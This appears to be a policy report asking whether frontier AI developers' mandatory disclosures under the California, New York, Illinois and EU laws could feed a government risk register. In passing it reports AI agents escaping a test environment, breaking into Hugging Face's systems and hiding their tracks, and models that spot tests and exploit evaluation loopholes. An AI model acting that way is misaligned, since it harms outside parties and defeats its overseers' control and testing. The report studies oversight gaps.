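# Could mandatory developer disclosures supply a government register of frontier AI risks?

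## What would a government need to know to keep a frontier AI risk register?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It can write, program, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, though each law sets its own threshold of computing power or revenue. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of human control; and systemic effects, for example on jobs.

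California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require frontier developers to report on some frontier AI risks. Whether a government could build a risk register from these reports depends first on what the register has to contain.

### How a national risk register works

A risk register is a maintained list of hazards that records, for each one, a scenario, its likelihood and impact, the evidence, the safeguards, and how much confidence the assessment deserves. The UK government publishes a well-developed one, the *National Risk Register 2026*, which came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country.

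The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess the register's 95 risks. For each risk, they start from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then rate the scenario's likelihood and impact. The five likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. These percentages are the chance of the event within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). To score it, they consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and base the score on the most severe consequences. Panels of experts from industry, charities, academia and local bodies then challenge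 the result.

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for instance, gets a 5 for impact and a 4 for likelihood, on the assumption that up to half the population develops symptoms. The assumption matters as much as the scores, because a milder scenario would be scored differently. Officials also revise the scores, and in the 2026 edition they raised the impact of losing the drinking water supply to 5 after further analysis suggested much worse effects on essential services than they had expected.

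The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a slow and continuous problem like climate change. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 of them. AI itself therefore does not appear on the grid of likelihood and impact. The main register instead treats AI as something that makes other risks worse, as when attackers use it to automate a cyberattack.

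A government can score AI risks as acute risks, and researchers in Australia have tried it. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how they applied the UK method to five AI threats with 64 experts. The experts estimated a 40–50% chance that wider access to dangerous capabilities would cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or 20 million dollars) within five years, and a 10–20% chance that loss of control would. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of the experts rated the government's current measures inadequate.

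A likelihood is of little use in any AI register unless its scenario and period are stated. The researchers compare loss of control to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, and 10–20% does fall in the same UK band. But the pandemic figure is the chance of a catastrophic scenario, while the Australian figure is the chance of anything above a fairly low threshold. The period also matters. Much of the danger from wider access is malicious, so UK assessors would estimate its likelihood over two years rather than five. If the yearly risk stays constant, 40–50% over five years is about 18–24% over two (1 − 0.6^0.4 and 1 − 0.5^0.4), which is one band lower. If the yearly risk is rising, the two-year figure is lower still.

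### What an AI entry would have to hold

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation in the summer of 2026. Once online, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide their tracks. A register entry for that kind of hazard would need nine fields.

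| Field | What the keeper records | For an escape during testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | The capability or behaviour that could do harm | An AI agent gets out of its test environment |
| Route to harm | The steps from the hazard to injury, damage or loss | The agent reaches the internet, breaks into an outside network and disables a service that people depend on |
| Models with the capability | Every model that could do it, released or not | Names and versions, including models in internal use only |
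| Likelihood | The chance of the reasonable worst case | A percentage band and a time window |
| Impact | The scale of harm if it happens | Deaths, costs and lost services, on a common scale |
| Safeguards and their strength | The barriers, and how well they hold | Network isolation and monitoring, with the results of attempts to defeat them |
| Incidents and near misses | What has already happened or almost happened | The Hugging Face intrusion, and escapes that staff stopped in time |
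| Confidence | How well the evidence supports the other fields | Low, if everything rests on one company's account |
| Date of last check | When someone last compared the entry with current models | A specific day |

A developer is well placed to know the parts of this that concern its model. But likelihood and impact depend heavily on conditions outside the company, such as who wants to misuse the model, how well hospitals and utilities defend their networks, and how quickly anyone can repair the damage. For example, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI can find unknown flaws in software, but that this protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes. A developer can't learn from its own tests whether anyone can do so.

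The safeguards field is easy to fill in badly, because a list of a company's safeguards does not show how well they work. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

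The register needs a separate field for confidence because a clean test result can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. When a developer reports that it tested for a capability and did not find it, an official has to record how reliable that result is, which depends on how the developer ran the test.

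Each entry needs a date because entries quickly become outdated. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well above that trend. At that pace, a year-old entry describes models that can complete tasks only about a fifth as long as current models can. Over the two-year window that UK assessors use for malicious threats, the length would grow about 28-fold. An entry on AI-enabled hacking therefore probably needs updating more often than one on flooding, which can go a year or two without much attention.

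### A register is more than a list of models or a log of incidents

People use "register" loosely for three kinds of document. A list of models records what exists, so it would include the OpenAI model, its developer and perhaps its release date. A log of incidents records what has happened, and would list the Hugging Face intrusion with a date and a description. A register of risks records what could happen. Its entry would cover the escape of any capable agent from any developer's test environment, including escapes much worse than the one that occurred.

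A risk register can include risks that have never produced an incident to log. The UK's pandemic entry concerns a pathogen that nobody has identified, so there is no outbreak of it to log. Some of the gravest AI hazards also have no incidents to log. Conversely, forty incidents might all belong to a single register entry, and an official could not estimate its likelihood from those incidents alone. The official would also need to know how many times agents ran without incident, how many near misses there were, and how many events no one noticed or reported.

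Reporting laws tend to produce material for lists and logs. Turning that material into a register takes further judgement, which someone in government has to be able to exercise.

### Does any government keep one?

The British government keeps an AI risk register, or did in early 2026, but outsiders cannot see it. The evidence comes from ministers' written answers, reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament. In one, Saqib Bhatti, then a minister in the science department, confirmed that the Central AI Risk Function owned an AI Risk Register (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). It listed individual risks with their likelihood and impact, and the government had committed to publishing it. When an MP asked how many risks it held, a minister gave no number but promised that publication would begin in spring 2024 (also in Parallel Parliament). That December, under a new government,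 Lord Vallance said only that ministers were "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The register does not appear to have been published since.

The UK government's AI risk register still existed on 25 February 2026, when Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote that it covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" and included loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has since closed the science department and split its work between three others. The government's closure notice, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, does not name the department that took over the register.

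The UK has kept a register that includes frontier AI risks, but it also covers other risks, and ministers have confirmed only a few of the nine fields above. It is unknown whether the register tracks which models have a capability, how strong the safeguards are or when anyone last checked. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, publishes a Register of Risks, but it covers online services. Other governments may well keep internal AI registers that they have never mentioned. There is no public, maintained register of frontier AI risks with fields like these that a government could copy.

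The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that the UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and it lists mandatory incident reporting among the missing measures. So the UK government, the only one known to have an AI risk register, has had to fill it without mandatory reports from frontier developers.

### Four ways to find out

A government can learn what it needs for a register by four routes.

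A disclosure duty legally requires a developer to report specified information without being asked. The report might be a safety framework (the company's document on how it assesses and manages severe risks), a summary of internal use, or notice of an incident. The legislature sets the categories in advance, and the developer decides what falls into them.

An information notice is a regulator's formal demand that a named company supply specified information, with penalties for refusal. It can demand more detailed material than a standing disclosure duty does, including test logs and internal messages. But the official who drafts it must already suspect there is something to ask about.

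A government can also test and inspect models itself. The AI Security Institute tests models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of this work on cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. This testing is not fully independent of the companies. The institute is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release. Testing can also go wrong. Narayan listed the institute, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the sources of the summer's incident reports.

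Finally, some information comes from outside the company, from intelligence agencies, academic researchers, victims, whistleblowers and rival firms. The same committee cites the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. A developer might see traces of this in its own usage data, but not what those actors do with another developer's model. Outside sources also matter when a government cannot compel a developer to disclose. Most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach, and some Chinese developers release models that anyone can download and run.

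Under both disclosure duties and information notices, a government relies on the developer's own account. Testing, inspection and outside sources let it learn independently about things the developer left out. The question is whether duties and notices can replace them.

### What "supply" could mean

"Could developers' reports supply a register?" has at least three readings, and the answer may differ for each.

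On the weakest reading of "supply", the reports give officials facts to use when they write a register entry. For example, a developer might report that an agent escaped, which model was involved and what the agent did. Almost any honest and reasonably detailed report would meet this standard.

A stronger reading is that officials could fill in most of the register's fields, for most hazards, from the reports companies send them. This could be true for some fields but not others, so the only way to find out is to compare the reports with the register field by field.

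The strongest reading is that the reports make independent knowledge unnecessary. The government could close its testing institute, stop consulting intelligence and outside research, and still keep a register that was no worse. This is much harder to establish than the other two readings, and better reporting forms would not be enough. An official who has only the developer's account cannot easily tell a complete report from one that omits the worst finding. British MPs worry about what happens when public and company safety assessments differ, but nobody would discover such a difference without a public assessment.

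People can easily confuse these readings. Someone who favours disclosure laws may show that reports contain useful facts, then treat testing as unnecessary. A sceptic may cite a concealed incident to dismiss reports that would have filled half the register. The strongest reading could hold in principle, because heavy penalties might make concealment rare and officials could compare one company's answers with another's. How well that works depends on what the laws require and what companies have done under them.

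## What must developers report under US state laws?

New York and Illinois copied most of the wording of their frontier AI laws from California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as oversight laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force since the start of 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

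### Which companies and risks California's SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes to the model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

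Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or any risk assessment. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, a start-up with billions in funding but few customers could train a model as capable as any on the market and tell the state very little about it.

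The Legislature expected the law's definitions to need updating. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no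 meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in similar form, harm from lawful federal activity, and falls in share prices.

The wording on human oversight excludes attacks that people direct. If a criminal gang used a model to write malware and directed the attack itself, the damage could run to many billions of dollars and still fall outside the definition. A government would surely want that risk in its register, but SB 53 does not require developers to assess it.

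### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write and publish a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another subject is how the company manages risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

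The developer also has to comply with what it wrote, and California can fine it if it doesn't. But the Act sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects, so the developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how good a safeguard has to be. Developers therefore have some reason to write vaguely, since one that promises specific tests by specific dates is easier to catch in a breach than one that promises to "consider" testing. Because each developer sets its own thresholds, two frameworks may not be comparable, and an official could not simply copy their thresholds into one register.

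Developers publish a second document, the transparency report, when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer, large or not, has to include seven items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on using it

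Those items are enough for a list of models, but they don't cover risk. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model.

The duty to publish a transparency report applies only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software. Sharing a model with third parties mainly so they can evaluate or help develop it does not count. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a report on it.

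### What developers tell the state about internal use

SB 53 covers unreleased models through confidential reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing, without needing its approval.

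This is the one routine report through which California could learn of a dangerous model before its release and before anything goes wrong. How much California learns depends on what assessments the company makes, because the Act requires a summary of "any" assessment but does not separately prescribe how often the company must assess its internal models or what an assessment must contain. The framework partly fills this gap, since the company must describe there how it assesses internal risk and then do what it described. A company whose framework promises a fresh assessment of every internal model will have much more to summarise than one whose framework promises a general annual review.

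The Legislature also left the contents of the summary open, so developers do not have to name the models concerned, state their capabilities, or report a probability. A conscientious company might include all of that, but a brief summary without it might still comply.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Every frontier developer, including the smaller ones, has to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES. The Act defines four kinds:

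1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, if someone dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. An injury or death that follows from "loss of control of a frontier model".
4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its own developer in order to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

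The threshold for reporting is high. If a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft as an incident. Loss of control, which the Act doesn't define, is likewise reportable only if it injures or kills someone. The Act's whistleblower provisions define an incident more broadly and include weight theft that causes only property loss.

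"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is harder to interpret. The natural reading is that a catastrophe must have happened, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The phrase could also cover smaller harm from a risk that might have become a catastrophe, for instance if a model helped with a biological weapon that made three people ill. The text does not settle which reading is right, and a company deciding whether to report has an interest in the narrower one.

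Deception is the only remaining category that can cover a near miss. A developer must report it only if the model used deceptive techniques against that developer to defeat controls or monitoring. An agent that escapes through an unguarded network connection may not have deceived anyone, so this condition could exclude incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. The developer must also judge that the behaviour shows a material increase in the risk of a disaster, and two honest safety teams could easily disagree about that.

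The exclusion for evaluations is reasonable because developers run tests that try to provoke deception, and Cal OES would be flooded with reports if each successful attempt counted as an incident. But these test results are also some of the best available evidence about loss of control, and they reach the state only if the developer includes them in a summary of a risk assessment.

### When a report is due and what it contains

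A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency rather than Cal OES.

Cal OES has to provide a reporting mechanism that includes four things:

- the date of the incident
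- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

That is enough for an official to open an entry in an incident log. To update a risk register, the official would also want to know which model was involved, which safeguard failed, how close the event came to something worse, and whether other models could do the same. The Legislature did not expressly require any of this. Fifteen days is often too soon to know the cause of a complicated failure, and a developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

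Members of the public can use the same mechanism. Cal OES must review what developers submit, while reviewing the public's reports is optional.

### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to routinely send that version to Cal OES.

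The Act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks these rules, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or departs from its own framework. Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they fail to.

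A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a negligible share for the biggest developers. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit over a concealed incident would hurt a company's reputation more than the fines would hurt its finances. Still, California's penalties are too light to support the argument that developers' reports are reliable because heavy penalties make concealment rare.

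### What New York adds from 2027

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Older descriptions of it are misleading because a 2026 amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one that closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 only after agreeing with legislators to amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

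The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. Incident reports also have the same four elements. The Act therefore has the same gaps, including the one for stolen weights. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

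New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" an incident, while New York's starts when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough facts to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone its report in New York by keeping an internal investigation open if the facts already support that belief. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

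New York also puts a new office within its Department of Financial Services in charge of the law, and gives it more control than Cal OES has. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. Each large developer must pay an assessment covering its pro rata share of the office's operating costs. The office could use this money to hire technical staff without depending on yearly state budget negotiations, although the Act doesn't require it to hire any.

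From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement is mostly about the company, and lists its names and addresses, its main owners (anyone with 5% or more, if the company is private) and three contact people who can answer the government's questions. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important details change. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. The filings amount to a business register, which an official can use to find whom to call after an incident.

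The rule-making power could be the most important part of the RAISE Act. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The examples in the Act are providing information after a critical safety incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. So New York could, without new legislation, require a follow-up report that names the model and explains the cause. The office can also decide what further information the disclosure statement must contain. It is uncertain how far the office can go before a developer challenges it in court. Cal OES has no comparable general power under SB 53.

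Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the Attorney General can seek them, and only from large developers.

### How the Illinois law differs

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The votes were 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

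The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the same template, with a 72-hour deadline, an annual disclosure statement, fees for large developers and New York's scale of penalties. Developers must report incidents both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. The requirements for incident reports, transparency reports and internal-use summaries apply when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit start only in 2028. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, as California does but New York does not.

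The main novelty is an annual audit. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in frontier model safety to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated, and how good its internal controls are.

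An auditor who has read the original documents is valuable to a government that can otherwise see only the company's own account. The auditor might notice that a published summary left out the worst finding in the underlying assessment, while officials in California and New York are not guaranteed the chance to do so. But the audit checks compliance with the developer's framework and disclosure duties, and a company can follow its framework perfectly while releasing a dangerous model. The Illinois government also sees less than the auditor does. The developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and the Act entitles officials who ask for the report only to a version with the permitted redactions.

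Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would make it easier to compare companies in a register, if they described their results in comparable terms.

### Who receives the reports, and what they must do with them

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
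| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
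| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| First annual report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

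The reports go to two emergency agencies, a financial regulator and an attorney general. None of the three laws requires these recipients to test a model, visit a developer or check a report against another source. They must "review" the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 does not tell Cal OES to review the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must provide a way to submit the summaries and protect them by limiting access to staff with a specific need to know, but it could comply with the letter of the Act without reading them.

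The states also differ on how reports can be shared. California allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. Illinois takes the same approach as California. New York's office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, which makes New York the more likely source if a federal agency tried to assemble a national register. None of the three states has to share what it receives, or tell the other two what it has received.

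Outsiders will see almost nothing of the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. Instead, Cal OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first is due to the Legislature and the Governor on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's public schedule for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists no filing yet. There are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, so Cal OES may have only a handful of cases to aggregate, or none. With so few cases, it would have to remove much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous. New York and Illinois allow slightly more disclosure, because their annual reports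 must also include any information the agency considers relevant to frontier model safety.

Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging "patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead describes a de facto national standard, since a developer of advanced models will operate in all three states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for what companies have to disclose, because the laws' definitions are nearly identical. "Patchwork" better describes how governments receive the reports, because each gets its own set under its own secrecy rules and none is responsible for combining them.

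### Will federal law override the state laws?

These reporting requirements could change if Congress passes a law that overrides, or "pre-empts", state AI laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

The federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. The conflict intensified in December 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. But an executive order can't override a state statute. Only Congress can do that, or an agency making a rule under powers that Congress gave it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no agency has such a power over state AI laws, and it has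 contested every federal move since December 2025. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from late October, identifies Colorado as the test case in court.

The most relevant proposal in Congress is a draft House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The ban on enforcement would probably reach SB 53 and its two successors, since all three regulate the companies that develop frontier models. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework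 that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The debate continued in October, when the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Congress has passed no such law, so the three state laws stand for now. More may follow, as CSIS also lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

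Federal pre-emption could help or harm a register, depending on whether Congress required at least as much disclosure as the states do now. One federal agency that received every developer's reports would be better placed to keep a register than three state offices that each hold part of the information. But a three-year ban on state enforcement with a weak federal duty would leave officials knowing less than they do today, while the models will change a great deal.

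Even without federal pre-emption, each state can also designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to its own and treat developers that meet it as compliant. In California, the federal standard need not require any report to the state, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports. New York requires developers to send its office a copy at the same time as they report to the federal government. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

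## What must developers tell the European AI Office?

In the European Union, developers report on frontier AI mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises companies providing general-purpose AI models in all 27 member countries. The EU AI Act calls these companies "providers" and places its heaviest duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk". The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

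### Which models carry systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Officials can use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, but they rarely need to, because the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has them.

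California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The EU treats a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations as carrying systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise, but California does not class it as a frontier model. The EU also has no revenue test for models with systemic risk, so a well-funded start-up with few customers, which would avoid most of SB 53, has the same basic legal duties in Europe as Google.

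The European Commission's *Article 52*, an annotated text of the next article, sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so the duty can arise before training finishes. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. None of the three state laws requires such a notice for each model.

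The provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might argue, for instance, that it used its computing power inefficiently and produced a mediocre model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

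The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces from the Act's recitals, include the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider. Designation is useful because computing power is a crude guide to danger. A small model trained on the outputs of a larger one can acquire many of its abilities at a fraction of the cost.

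The Commission can designate a model that a provider failed to notify, but it has to learn of the model first. Outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power a provider used. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' "self-declarations". The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

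### The missing list of models

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article has applied since August 2025, but it sets no deadline for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore have no official way to check which models are in the class, or whether a provider has persuaded the Commission to leave one out.

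Even a complete list would not be a register of risks, because it would only list models. Two models could both be listed for exceeding 10^25 operations even if one was far more dangerous. The list would help fill only one of the nine register fields, the one for models that have a given capability, and only partly, because it would not record which capability each model had.

### What Article 55 requires

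Once a model is in the class, its provider has four further duties under Article 55, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- track, document and report serious incidents, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay"
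- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft

The main difference from the US state laws is that the EU requires providers to assess their models' systemic risks. California asks a large developer for a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, and otherwise mostly holds it to the commitments in its own framework. A European provider that did no assessment has broken the law, even if it honestly says it has nothing to report. Providers must also reduce the risks they find.

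This gives a register keeper more assurance that a company has assessed a risk than the state laws can. If a summary sent to Cal OES has little detail, the risk might be low, the company might have looked at it only briefly, or its framework might not have required a closer look. The AI Office, however, can treat a missing assessment as a breach in itself.

The EU's duties also cover more kinds of risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, offensive cyber use, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not exclude attacks that people direct. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a criminal gang using a model to write malware, but the EU's rules cover this as offensive cyber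 use.

However, a provider that must carry out an assessment does not necessarily have to submit it. Under the Act itself, the main safety information that a provider must send unprompted is the notification and any incident reports. It must also document its evaluations, but it only has to hand over the documents when the AI Office asks. A thorough assessment could therefore stay in the company's files, where it would be no use to a register.

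The Act also defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's law limits its own category to particular kinds of AI failure. But an agent that staff stop just in time has probably caused none of these harms. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

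### What signatories of the Code of Practice send

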